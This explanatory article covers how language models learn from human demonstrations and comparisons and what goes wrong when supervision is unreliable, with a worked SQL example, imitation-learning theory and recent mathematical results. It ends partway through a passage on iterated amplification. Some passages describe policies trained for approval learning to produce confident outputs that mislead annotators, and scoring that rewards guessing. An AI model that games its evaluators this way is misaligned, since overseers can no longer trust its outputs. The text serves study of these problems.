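# Training AI on Human Demonstrations and Preferences, and What Happens When Human Supervision Becomes Unreliable

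## Training on human demonstrations and human judgements

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, and their developers have trained them to do what people want in two main ways. In the first, people write examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In the second, people compare answers that the model has written, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Both methods assume that these people can supply good examples and sound judgements. That was never quite true, since people make mistakes even in ordinary work, and it gets harder to defend as models take on tasks that few people, and sometimes nobody, can do or check.

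*Supervision* is whatever humans provide to indicate what a model should do: demonstrations, comparisons, or labels such as "correct" and "incorrect". It is unreliable when it often differs from what the person giving it would want with full knowledge and enough time. For example, an annotator might approve a program without noticing that it deletes the wrong file. Two annotators with different tastes may both be reliable, because each is judged against what they themselves would want.

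### Pretraining and post-training

Development starts with pretraining. Engineers take a very large body of text, mostly from the internet and from books, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. Pretraining also teaches skills, since a model needs some grasp of programming to predict the next line of a working program well. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) describes the result as a model with knowledge and skills that nobody can yet easily put to use. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because questions on the web often come in lists.

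Post-training makes such a model usable. Much of it is elicitation, which means getting a model to use knowledge or skill it already has. Classic post-training has two stages, and one example prompt can illustrate both. Suppose an analyst at an online shop asks for a database query in SQL that lists the customers who ordered something in 2025 but nothing in 2026.

In the demonstration stage, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a contractor writes an answer to this prompt by hand. The answer consists of a query and a sentence of explanation. The query selects everyone who ordered in 2025, then removes anyone whose customer number appears in the 2026 orders. Training makes the model more likely to give this answer to this prompt, and does the same for thousands of other prompt-answer pairs. Ye and colleagues note that by the end of SFT, the model has typically learned the right format and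 shows part of what it gained from pretraining.

But the contractor's query has a hidden fault. The shop lets guests order without an account, so some orders have a blank customer number. The contractor used SQL's "NOT IN" to exclude a list of customer numbers, and if that list contains even one blank, the query returns no customers, because SQL treats any comparison with a blank as unknown. The query runs without an error and reports that the shop has lost no customers. A slightly longer query using "NOT EXISTS" avoids this problem.

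In the comparison stage, the model writes two answers to the prompt, say one of each kind, and an annotator picks the better one. Each entry in the resulting dataset holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict these choices and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Comparisons are appealing because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Someone who could write neither query might still run both on the shop's database and see that one returns no results.

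Researchers call the model in its role as a chooser of outputs a *policy*: a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. All of post-training changes the policy, and developers need a way to say by how much. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which for a single prompt is

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(y) · ln( new(y) / old(y) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the new policy favours outputs that were rare under the old one. Take the two queries as the only possible outputs. If the old policy gave each a probability of 50% and the new one gives the careful query 90%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the demonstrations had left the careful query at only 1%, the same move to 90% comes to about 3.82, ten times as much.

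Developers commonly penalize the policy for this distance during preference training, so that it stays near its starting point, where the annotators' choices are still a decent guide. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so if the demonstrations have made an error almost certain, correcting it incurs a large penalty, even when the annotators see the error plainly.

Leading laboratories have since supplemented human demonstrations and comparisons with judgements by other AI models, sometimes made against written principles (Anthropic calls its own set a constitution), and with tasks that a program can mark, for instance by running code against tests. The marked tasks are used in reinforcement learning, which Alexander Wei of OpenAI described to Scientific American as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad, a description that does not specify who or what judges the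 behaviour. In July 2025 Wei's team announced a model with a gold-medal score on problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. A colleague, Jerry Tworek, said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train ChatGPT Agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. OpenAI did not disclose the details. People still write the principles and choose the tests, and three former olympiad medallists graded that model's proofs.

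### True quality, human approval and trained reward

Each answer to the analyst's prompt has three values that are easily confused. Its *true quality* is how well it serves what the analyst wants, judged with full knowledge of the facts, including the guest orders. *Human approval* is the judgement an actual annotator reaches in the minutes available. The *trained reward* is the score the learning process assigns after fitting those judgements. In RLHF the reward model computes this score, and in DPO it is implicit in the policy.

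True quality, the annotator's judgement and the reward model's score can differ on a single query. The careful version has higher true quality, but a hurried annotator may approve the faulty one, which is shorter and comes with a cleaner explanation. A reward model fitted to many such choices may then give high scores to clean explanations in general, even when they accompany queries that the same annotator would have rejected at a glance.

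Collecting more comparisons, especially on outputs the policy has recently begun to produce, brings the trained reward closer to human approval. It brings approval closer to true quality only to the extent that annotators' errors are random and cancel out. If many annotators miss the blank customer numbers for the same reason, a larger dataset trains the reward model to predict their mistake more accurately. Ye and colleagues think errors on complex writing tasks do tend to be systematic, because they come from failures of reasoning or from social bias. The policy is optimised against the trained reward alone. In the pattern they describe, performance rises at first and later falls as the trained reward and the real objective diverge.

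True quality is also the hardest of the three to measure, especially where supervision is weak, because if experts cannot tell which answers are right, an experimenter usually cannot either. Experimenters, including Ye and colleagues, commonly address this problem by choosing tasks with known answers and using a weaker supervisor, either a small model that often errs or people working under time pressure. This makes true quality measurable but the experiment less realistic. A hurried worker on an easy task may not make the same mistakes as an expert on a task at the edge of the field, and experiments of this design cannot show whether the difference matters.

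### How supervision fails

Sometimes people cannot produce a good example. The contractor who wrote the faulty query had never heard of the problem with blanks, and the model learned to make the same mistake. This also happens with real code. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reproduced the kinds of bug that human programmers write. Comparisons can still work when people cannot write a good example, as long as somebody can recognise the better answer.

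Sometimes people cannot judge an output in the time they have. The annotator would probably find the missing customers with a day and a copy of the database, but probably not in five minutes. The problem isn't confined to careless work. Ye and colleagues also report that training data for ChatGPT contained flaws even though reviewers had rated it "flawless". Judging becomes harder still when there are many outputs to check. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that AI could yet manage olympiad problems in real time, and said of the long proofs that training would have to mark, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". A competent grader can check one such proof, but training would produce too many. The gold-medal score came a month later, and The Decoder inferred that OpenAI had found a more general method than expert feedback on every step. So a shortage of judges need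 not stop progress in capability, though it does mean that people check less of what the training rewards.

Sometimes the output also misleads the judge. A confident explanation, or a worked example that happens to include no guest orders, can lead an annotator to the wrong verdict even when there is time to check, because nothing suggests that checking is needed. Unlike the difficulty of a task, this problem can grow during training. If misleading features win approval, training a policy for approval makes them more common. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the model aiming to deceive.

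### Beyond human ability, task by task

Models exceed human ability on some tasks before others, so people lose the ability to supervise them task by task rather than all at once. When this happens on a given task depends on which people are supervising, how much time they have and what tools they can use. A mathematical release of October 2026 shows how uneven the result can be.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model was given roughly 4,000 problems, so by the company's own count it made progress on fewer than one in ten. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service. Many of the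 papers are more than 100 pages long, and according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the model achieved.

OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledged that some results without a formal, computer-checked proof could be faulty (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). It released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three within a day. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. Of the remaining 719, 300 had their main results formally proved in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, by Signal Desk's count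 in *'Pure insanity'* (2026). Another 14 had needed repairs by 10 October, a rate that Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal at the frontier of mathematics in *On mass-produced math* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

OpenAI could not have trained on human demonstrations of this material, because the problems were open and nobody had a solution to write down. Human comparisons would have been possible, but a mathematician with an afternoon to compare two 100-page papers would have had to judge them largely by exposition, citations and general plausibility. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, Infobae reports.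 His complaint is about the writing, and a badly written proof may still be correct, so human judges could reject good work as easily as they could accept bad work.

Mathematicians are still excellent judges of the writing itself, though, and they write better than the model. People edited its paper on the Riemann zeta function, a central object in the study of prime numbers, to make it readable. Any mathematician reading such a manuscript may be able to improve its prose, even when none of them could have produced its argument and few can check it.

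Tools can also extend what people are able to check. The zeta paper is 199 pages long, but its result has a Lean proof, and the formal statement of that result takes up nine lines. Someone who trusts Lean need only check that those nine lines match the paper's claim, which an expert can easily do. Someone still has to do it, though, and Leech and colleagues wrote that as of 10 October nobody had confirmed for the release as a whole that the formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. A team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and found that its Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes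 that the Lean code does solve the problem, but a reader who assumed that it verified the paper's argument would have been misled.

Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a theorem has a precise statement and a program can check its proof. A developer of OpenAI's olympiad model told Scientific American that the tasks that matter for artificial general intelligence (systems about as capable as people across most intellectual work) will be more loosely specified and not easy to judge as correct.

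## How a model learns from demonstrations, and how it copies their mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavioural cloning, a method from robotics in which engineers record what a person does in each situation and train a policy to give high probability to the same actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt together with whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training lowers a single number, the loss:

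loss(π) = average over all demonstrations (x, y) of −ln π(y | x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the demonstrator's answer, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that answer. Because the policy writes one token at a time, log π(y | x) is a sum with one term per token. A token that the policy gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token that it gave a 1% probability adds about 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the policy most strongly where the demonstrator wrote a token that the policy had given a low probability.

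*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which applies the method to agents that operate websites, points out that the loss gives every token in a response the same weight, whether it belongs to the action the agent executes or to filler in its reasoning. The error in the contractor's database query is in the two words "NOT IN", and they count for no more than two words of the friendly explanation underneath.

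Now suppose that many demonstrators could answer the same prompt, and write human(y) for the share of them who would give answer y. With unlimited demonstrations, the average loss on that prompt is

Σ human(y) · (−ln π(y)) = H(human) + KL(human ‖ π).

The entropy, H(human), measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are, and the policy can't change it. Training can therefore reduce only the KL divergence, which pushes the policy towards giving every answer exactly as often as the demonstrators do. The demonstrators come first in this divergence, whereas the new policy comes first in the penalty used in preference training. With the demonstrators first, the divergence becomes very large if the policy almost rules out something they sometimes do. A good clone therefore has to give some probability to everything they do, including their mistakes.

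Suppose 80% of contractors write the careful query and 20% write the faulty one. A policy that also splits 80 to 20 has an average loss of 0.50. A policy that writes the faulty query only 1% of the time would be far more useful to the analyst, but its loss is higher, at 0.93, because it imitates the contractors less accurately.

In practice most prompts have only one demonstration, so the 20% of demonstrations that are wrong are spread over many prompts of the same kind. If nothing in those prompts distinguishes the ones contractors got wrong, a perfect clone can't tell them apart, and it will also err on 20% of new prompts when developers sample from it normally. If some feature of the prompts does predict the mistakes, the clone learns that pattern. For example, if the hurried contractors received all the German prompts, the clone will make more mistakes in German.

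Developers can also have the model always give its most probable answer. In this example, it would then always give the careful query and do better than the people it copied. But with the same setting, if 60% of demonstrators make an error, the model will always make it.

The training loss doesn't reveal copied mistakes, because a model that reproduces every error in the demonstrations has the lowest possible loss. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that demonstrations may contain errors and a mixture of operators' styles, and recommends having a policy carry out whole tasks before judging it.

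### Copied bugs and misconceptions

Pretraining minimises the same loss on text from the internet, so people who have posted code or opinions online have unintentionally served as demonstrators. Researchers could study what early language models had learned from this text.

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan tested GitHub Copilot on C and C++ code where programmers had once introduced a security vulnerability. They gave Copilot the code leading up to the mistake and had it write what came next. It reproduced the vulnerability more often than the programmers' later fix, though in many cases it wrote neither. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but the comparison favored Copilot because it included only cases where the humans had made a mistake.

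In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to give fewer true answers, as one would expect if they were better at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. The researchers had kept many of the questions because GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, failed them, so the scores are a poor guide to how often such models were wrong in ordinary use.

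Both results are from an earlier period, and most of the models first tested on TruthfulQA had not been trained on human preferences. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) lists RLHF and DPO among the techniques that have since reduced false statements, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Preference training can remove a false belief that is widespread on the web because annotators know it is false or can look it up. Security flaws are harder to remove this way, since a reviewer can overlook one as easily as the code's author did.

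### How small errors add up over a long task

When an agent looks up records, writes a query, reads the result and drafts a report, each step changes the situation it faces next. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrator encountered. A driver who stays in the lane never shows how to steer back from the edge of the road, so a model trained to copy that driver has nothing to imitate if it drifts there, and may drift further.

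Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a limit on how much harm compounding errors can do. Suppose a clone departs from its expert on a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations the expert meets, and the task has T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1. The clone's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most εT². With an error rate of 0.01 and 50 steps, this limit is 25. If errors did not compound, it would be εT, or 0.5.

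Some tasks reach the bound. An average error rate of 1% over 50 steps can come from a 50% chance of error on the first step and no errors after it. If that mistake ruins all 50 steps, the expected number of ruined steps is 25.

In most tasks, errors compound less than this. For example, suppose every word in a text has a British and an American spelling, and a clone copies the style of the previous word. On each word, it has a 1% chance of slipping and switching to the other style, which it then keeps until the next slip. Starting from British spelling, it writes about 9.4 of 50 words in the wrong style on average. The compounding is still severe, since this is nearly twenty times as many wrong words as there would be if each slip affected only one word. The formula for this average comes from an example by Kääriäinen, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite in *A Reduction of Imitation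 Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then run it and record the situations it gets into, including those that follow from its own mistakes. The expert says what they would have done in each situation, and the engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. At the end they keep the policy that did best on validation. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a kart-racing game with a human expert and in Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method.

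Its guarantee depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. The learner does worse than the expert by at most uTε plus a constant, where ε now measures error in the situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to this gap if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the gap grows at most in proportion to T. When an early mistake can't be repaired, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic in T again.

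DAgger also needs an expert who understands situations they would never have got into themselves. Suppose an agent has run the faulty query and received an empty table. A contractor who has never heard of the problem with blanks will say the agent should report that the shop has lost no customers, and DAgger will add this to the dataset as a correct answer. Or suppose a model is halfway through a 150-page proof of an unfamiliar kind. A mathematician who could not have got that far will struggle to say what the next line should be. Collecting labels where the model goes wrong extends supervision to more situations without improving the quality of the labels.

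*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revised the view, suggested by the quadratic bound, that cloning is fragile on any long task. Its analysis starts from the number of demonstrations and the logarithmic loss that language models use, whereas Ross and Bagnell took the error rate per step as given and asked how much damage it could do. Minimising this loss fits the policy to the expert's whole sequences of actions, because the log-probabilities of the individual tokens add up to the log-probability of the complete answer.

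The result is simplest to state for a finite set of M candidate policies that includes the expert's own. After training on n demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the clone's distribution over complete sequences and the expert's is at most 2 ln(M/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. If each complete sequence earns a score between 0 and 1, the clone's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most the square root of that bound. With 10,000 demonstrations and ln(M/δ) equal to 50, the shortfall is at most 0.1, regardless of the number of steps. A longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from, so the error per step can fall as the task gets longer.

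This depends on several conditions. The set of candidate policies must contain the expert's. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, or the number of candidates grows with the length of the task. The total reward must also stay within fixed limits. If every step can earn up to 1, the maximum total grows with T, and for an expert who acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed to hold the shortfall at a fixed level can still grow with the square of T. Foster and colleagues compare the clone only with the expert, who need not be any good. A faithful clone of careless contractors therefore satisfies the theorem, even if it loses the shop as many customers as the contractors do.

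The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the model can represent its expert exactly. A small model trained to copy a large one cannot, and probably no model captures the full variety of text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning. It constructs cases in which some policy the model can represent stays close to the expert at every sequence length, but the policy that minimises the loss gets worse in proportion to the length. Other estimators would avoid this in principle, but they would need an impractical amount of computation. The paper also proves that every objective that adds up losses over single steps has this weakness, including those in interactive methods such as DAgger.

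Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) fit this account. The learners saw only part of the state of their environment, and cloning's performance fell markedly as tasks grew longer, while DAgger's fell less. In earlier experiments on similar tasks, where learners could represent their experts' policies, performance depended little on task length. The paper suggests that the mismatch between learner and expert matters more than a shortage of demonstrations.

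The problem is worse for robots. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that, with continuous movements, errors can grow exponentially over time whatever the learning procedure. Engineers therefore have to change the data or have the robot carry out several actions each time it runs the policy. The proof does not apply directly to language models, because text consists of discrete tokens.

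### When the demonstrator sees or knows more than the model

A demonstration records what a person did but seldom why, so a clone can learn the wrong reason for an action. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this *causal confusion* in 2019. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone trained on recordings that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recordings very well, because braking lasts for many frames and the light is on for nearly all of them. On the road, the clone may never start to brake, because the light stays off until it does. It would have driven better if the dashboard had been hidden, despite having less information.

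The same thing can happen with text. Suppose skilled contractors write the careful query whenever a table's description allows blank customer numbers, and all such tables in the training data happen to have "orders" in their names. A policy that relies on the name will have a low loss, but will fail on a table called "sales" that also allows blank customer numbers. More demonstrations from the same shop would not help. A DAgger-style correction might help if the learner encountered tables where relying on the name produces the wrong query, because the expert would label those cases with the right one.

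Demonstrators sometimes answer from knowledge that the model lacks. Asked where the town of Benedict is, a contractor correctly writes "Hubbard County". A model that never learned this from pretraining can lower its loss by storing the fact. It can also lower its loss by learning to name a specific county whenever anyone asks about a small town, and it will then do the same for towns it has no information about. Demonstrations that are all true could therefore teach a model to make up answers. Conversely, a contractor who writes "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered trains it to withhold information it has.

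John Schulman, Leo Gao and Yoav Goldberg had each raised the worry about invented facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, and short factual questions based on Wikidata, a public database. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of examples and sampled many answers. If the right answer never appeared, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

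The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped early, after five to ten passes through the data, they had learned few of the unknown facts, and including those facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes they had learned them all and lost accuracy elsewhere. A copy trained only on unknown facts answered 37.5% of test questions correctly at the early stopping point and 25.8% at the end. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where one place is could cause a wrong answer about who founded something else.

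Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", in a dataset where half the facts were unknown. With early stopping, this model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while a model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, so the model had also learned to say "I don't know" to some questions it could have answered correctly. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Meta's Llama 3 had the same concern and kept their fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

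Evidence from one model and one type of question is limited, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect on models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. In their main experiment, accuracy on facts the model already knew, but which were absent from the training data, fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. That accuracy held steady when they trained only on known facts.

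Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether imitation was the cause by training on invented facts. If fine-tuning simply teaches a model to answer regardless of what it knows, all unfamiliar facts should do similar damage. Some of the invented facts were about places with plausible names, such as "Bergadena", and others were about random strings of characters. Training on the plausible names led to wrong answers about real cities such as Milan, and adding more of them increased the damage. The random strings did almost no damage, even with a million new facts. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that a main cause is interference, in which the model represents similar things in overlapping ways, so learning about one disturbs what it had stored about another. When they added a penalty for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of the model, the loss shrank to about 2 points and the model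 still learned the new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to produce the answer in irrelevant contexts.

This weakens imitation as an explanation of why fine-tuned models forget. It is weaker evidence about questions whose answers the model never knew, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered that question correctly before. The case for imitation is stronger on questions the model never knew the answers to. Gekhman and colleagues cite Kang and colleagues, who found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions mimic the responses paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. If those responses were confident answers, the model answers confidently too.

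A model can make things up even when its demonstrators know no more than it does. Kalai and colleagues show that a model fitted to entirely true text will still produce falsehoods, because some facts follow no pattern. They expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there exactly once. Post-training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so developers who use these scores to choose between models will tend to pick the one that guesses.

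## Whether an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

A perfect clone that repeats its demonstrators' mistakes seems unable to do better than they did. Leike, Krueger and colleagues accepted this limit in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), except that a machine can carry out human actions faster and more consistently than a person. They doubted that imitation would keep up with other training methods in the long run, but thought imitators might still be useful as research assistants.

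Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, put the limit much higher. They consider a model that predicts text by all sorts of people. They argue that if developers have it predict only humans, the most they can get from it is what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They call this level "max human".

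The ceiling on an imitator's performance therefore depends on whose performance counts as the source's. A model trained on the work of a thousand contractors might surpass the average contractor, the best one, or all thousand working together, which are very different achievements.

### Cancelling independent errors

Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time, and with 101 people, about 98% of the time. Voting can't correct an error that everyone shares. If people are right 75% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, and all share a false belief about the remaining fifth, each person is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority can't be right on more than 80% of the questions, however many people vote.

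Training on many people's answers amounts to collecting such votes, because a clone learns how often people give each answer. Whether the majority wins depends on how developers sample from the model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that ordinary sampling never beats the best demonstrator if all k demonstrators contribute equally to every kind of question. The clone's distribution is then the average of theirs, and so is its expected score:

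score(clone) = (1/k) · [score(1) + … + score(k)] ≤ score(best demonstrator).

Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most probable answers more often. Temperature, written τ, raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to 1. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, a model that imitates them gives the more popular answer 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. Near zero, it almost always gives the majority's answer.

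Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models on text records of games from the website Lichess, and limited each model's data to games by players below a certain skill rating. The records included moves and results but no rules, pictures of the board or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move five times in a row.

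At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. They surpassed their players only at low temperatures. On average, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from a position by only about two percentage points, but it helped far more in a few positions, as one would expect if it mainly removed occasional blunders.

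A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves vary less, which leaves less for a majority to correct. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random slips, but more than random slips separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. The paper's measurements fit this explanation but cover only positions that recur in many games, which excludes most positions after the opening. Zhang and colleagues also say that the experiment offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and many people play at 1500.

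In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied when the effect occurs. They invented a world of fictional people and places, used simulated experts to write about it, and trained language models on the text. In one experiment, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer could be the most common one even if only a fifth of the experts gave it, because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. With popular misconceptions, such as those TruthfulQA collects, many people share the same wrong answer.

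A model can also do better than any one expert if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, accuracy approached 100% with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, because specialists supplied more of the text on each subject. In the case of the analyst's database query, if the few contractors who know about blank customer numbers wrote most of the demonstrations involving guest orders, the careful query would be the most common answer in the data, even though most contractors would get the query wrong.

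In the hardest experiment, the model had to combine two facts when no single expert knew both. For example, one expert might know where somebody was born, and another might know which country that town is in. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. No expert could have given these answers alone, although the training data contained every fact they required. The experts were simulated, and Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

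### Predicting people and imitating them

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what somebody will write can take more skill than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. A person can write "7,387 = 83 × 89" by multiplying 83 and 89, but a model that reads from left to right sees 7,387 first and has to find the factors. For primes hundreds of digits long, no known method can do this in a practical amount of time on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky did not expect language models to do it either, but a model that could would have a lower training loss. The results section of a scientific paper is hard to predict for a similar reason, because the researchers ran the experiment and the model has to predict what they found.

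This refutes the argument that training on human text gives a model no reason to become more capable than the people who wrote it. It is weaker evidence about what training will produce in practice. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that a model with limited resources will not learn everything that would lower its loss. Predicting a person's random slips is rarely worth the resources, and the simplest way to predict a systematic error may be to reproduce the reasoning that led to it. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, compared predicting human text to a game of rock paper scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a player can win a third of the games without it.

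Even if a model acquires greater skill than the people it imitates, its output may not show it. Yudkowsky imagines an actress who knows somebody well enough to predict their mistakes and makes the same mistakes when playing that person. The audience sees the errors, though she need not be as error-prone as her character. Likewise, a model may have learned enough in pretraining to write the careful query and still write the faulty one, because it predicts that a contractor would. The skill would show with the list of primes, because the text puts a hard question before its answer.

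Christiano also asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the internal work it does to predict what people would say, or the human-like reasoning it produces by making those predictions. He proposed comparing the model's direct forecast of a news event with the forecast it reaches by predicting how a person would reason about the event step by step. If the second is better, much of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought each approach was better in some ways and that direct forecasting would eventually be better overall, but he expected AI to transform society well before then.

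One comment on the LessWrong version of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound as a model continues its own text. For example, one false statement in a model's commentary on a chess game can spoil everything that follows. Models now write proofs of more than 100 pages, so errors do not always ruin long outputs. But laboratories no longer train their best models by imitation alone, and for this reason one reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that the abilities of a purely predictive model had become an academic question by 2024. The achievements of current models are therefore weak evidence about what imitation can do on its own.

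### Conditioning on a better author

If a model writes what it expects from a typical contractor, developers can change which author it expects. Conditioning a predictive model means restricting its predictions to cases that fit an observation, usually by putting that observation in the prompt. For example, the prompt could say that a senior database engineer wrote the query and two colleagues reviewed it. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which the model receives evidence that a researcher has started a project and predicts what the researcher will have produced a year later.

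A developer can condition a model only on things that could appear in its data. A statement that two colleagues reviewed a query can also appear above a faulty query, so including the statement makes a correct query more likely only to the extent that such statements tend to accompany correct queries.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Tom Shlomi suggested that a good enough predictor could play chess at a superhuman level if it were conditioned on winning. It would be trained on games whose winner is named before the moves, then given a prompt that says its side wins. A commenter called titotal replied that it would still be matching patterns in human games.

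A small calculation supports some of titotal's doubt. Suppose that in some position people choose moves A, B and C 70%, 29% and 1% of the time, and win 40%, 50% and 95% of those games. Among the games they win, the shares are about 64%, 33% and 2%. Conditioning on a win roughly doubles the share of C, the best move, but the model will still rarely play it, because people rarely find it. A more demanding condition, such as a win against the strongest chess program, would favour C much more. But the training data would contain few such games, so the model would have to extrapolate.

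Hubinger and colleagues impose their max-human limit because, if a prompt calls for work that no group of people could have done, the most plausible author is another AI, which may not be safe to imitate. They accept that their approach will stop working at some level of ability, but hope that models below that level can help align the ones above it.

### Improving the demonstrator

*Iterated amplification* avoids the limit of unaided human ability by giving the model a better source to imitate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed having a person answer questions with the help of several copies of the model, then training the model on the joint answers.

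Leike and colleagues give the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person asks one copy of the model for the country's population, another how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and a third how long pineapples stay in storage. If the answers are six million people, two pineapples and one week, the person multiplies six million by two, divides by 52 and gets about 230,000. This step is called amplification, because the person and the copies together can answer a question the model could not answer alone.

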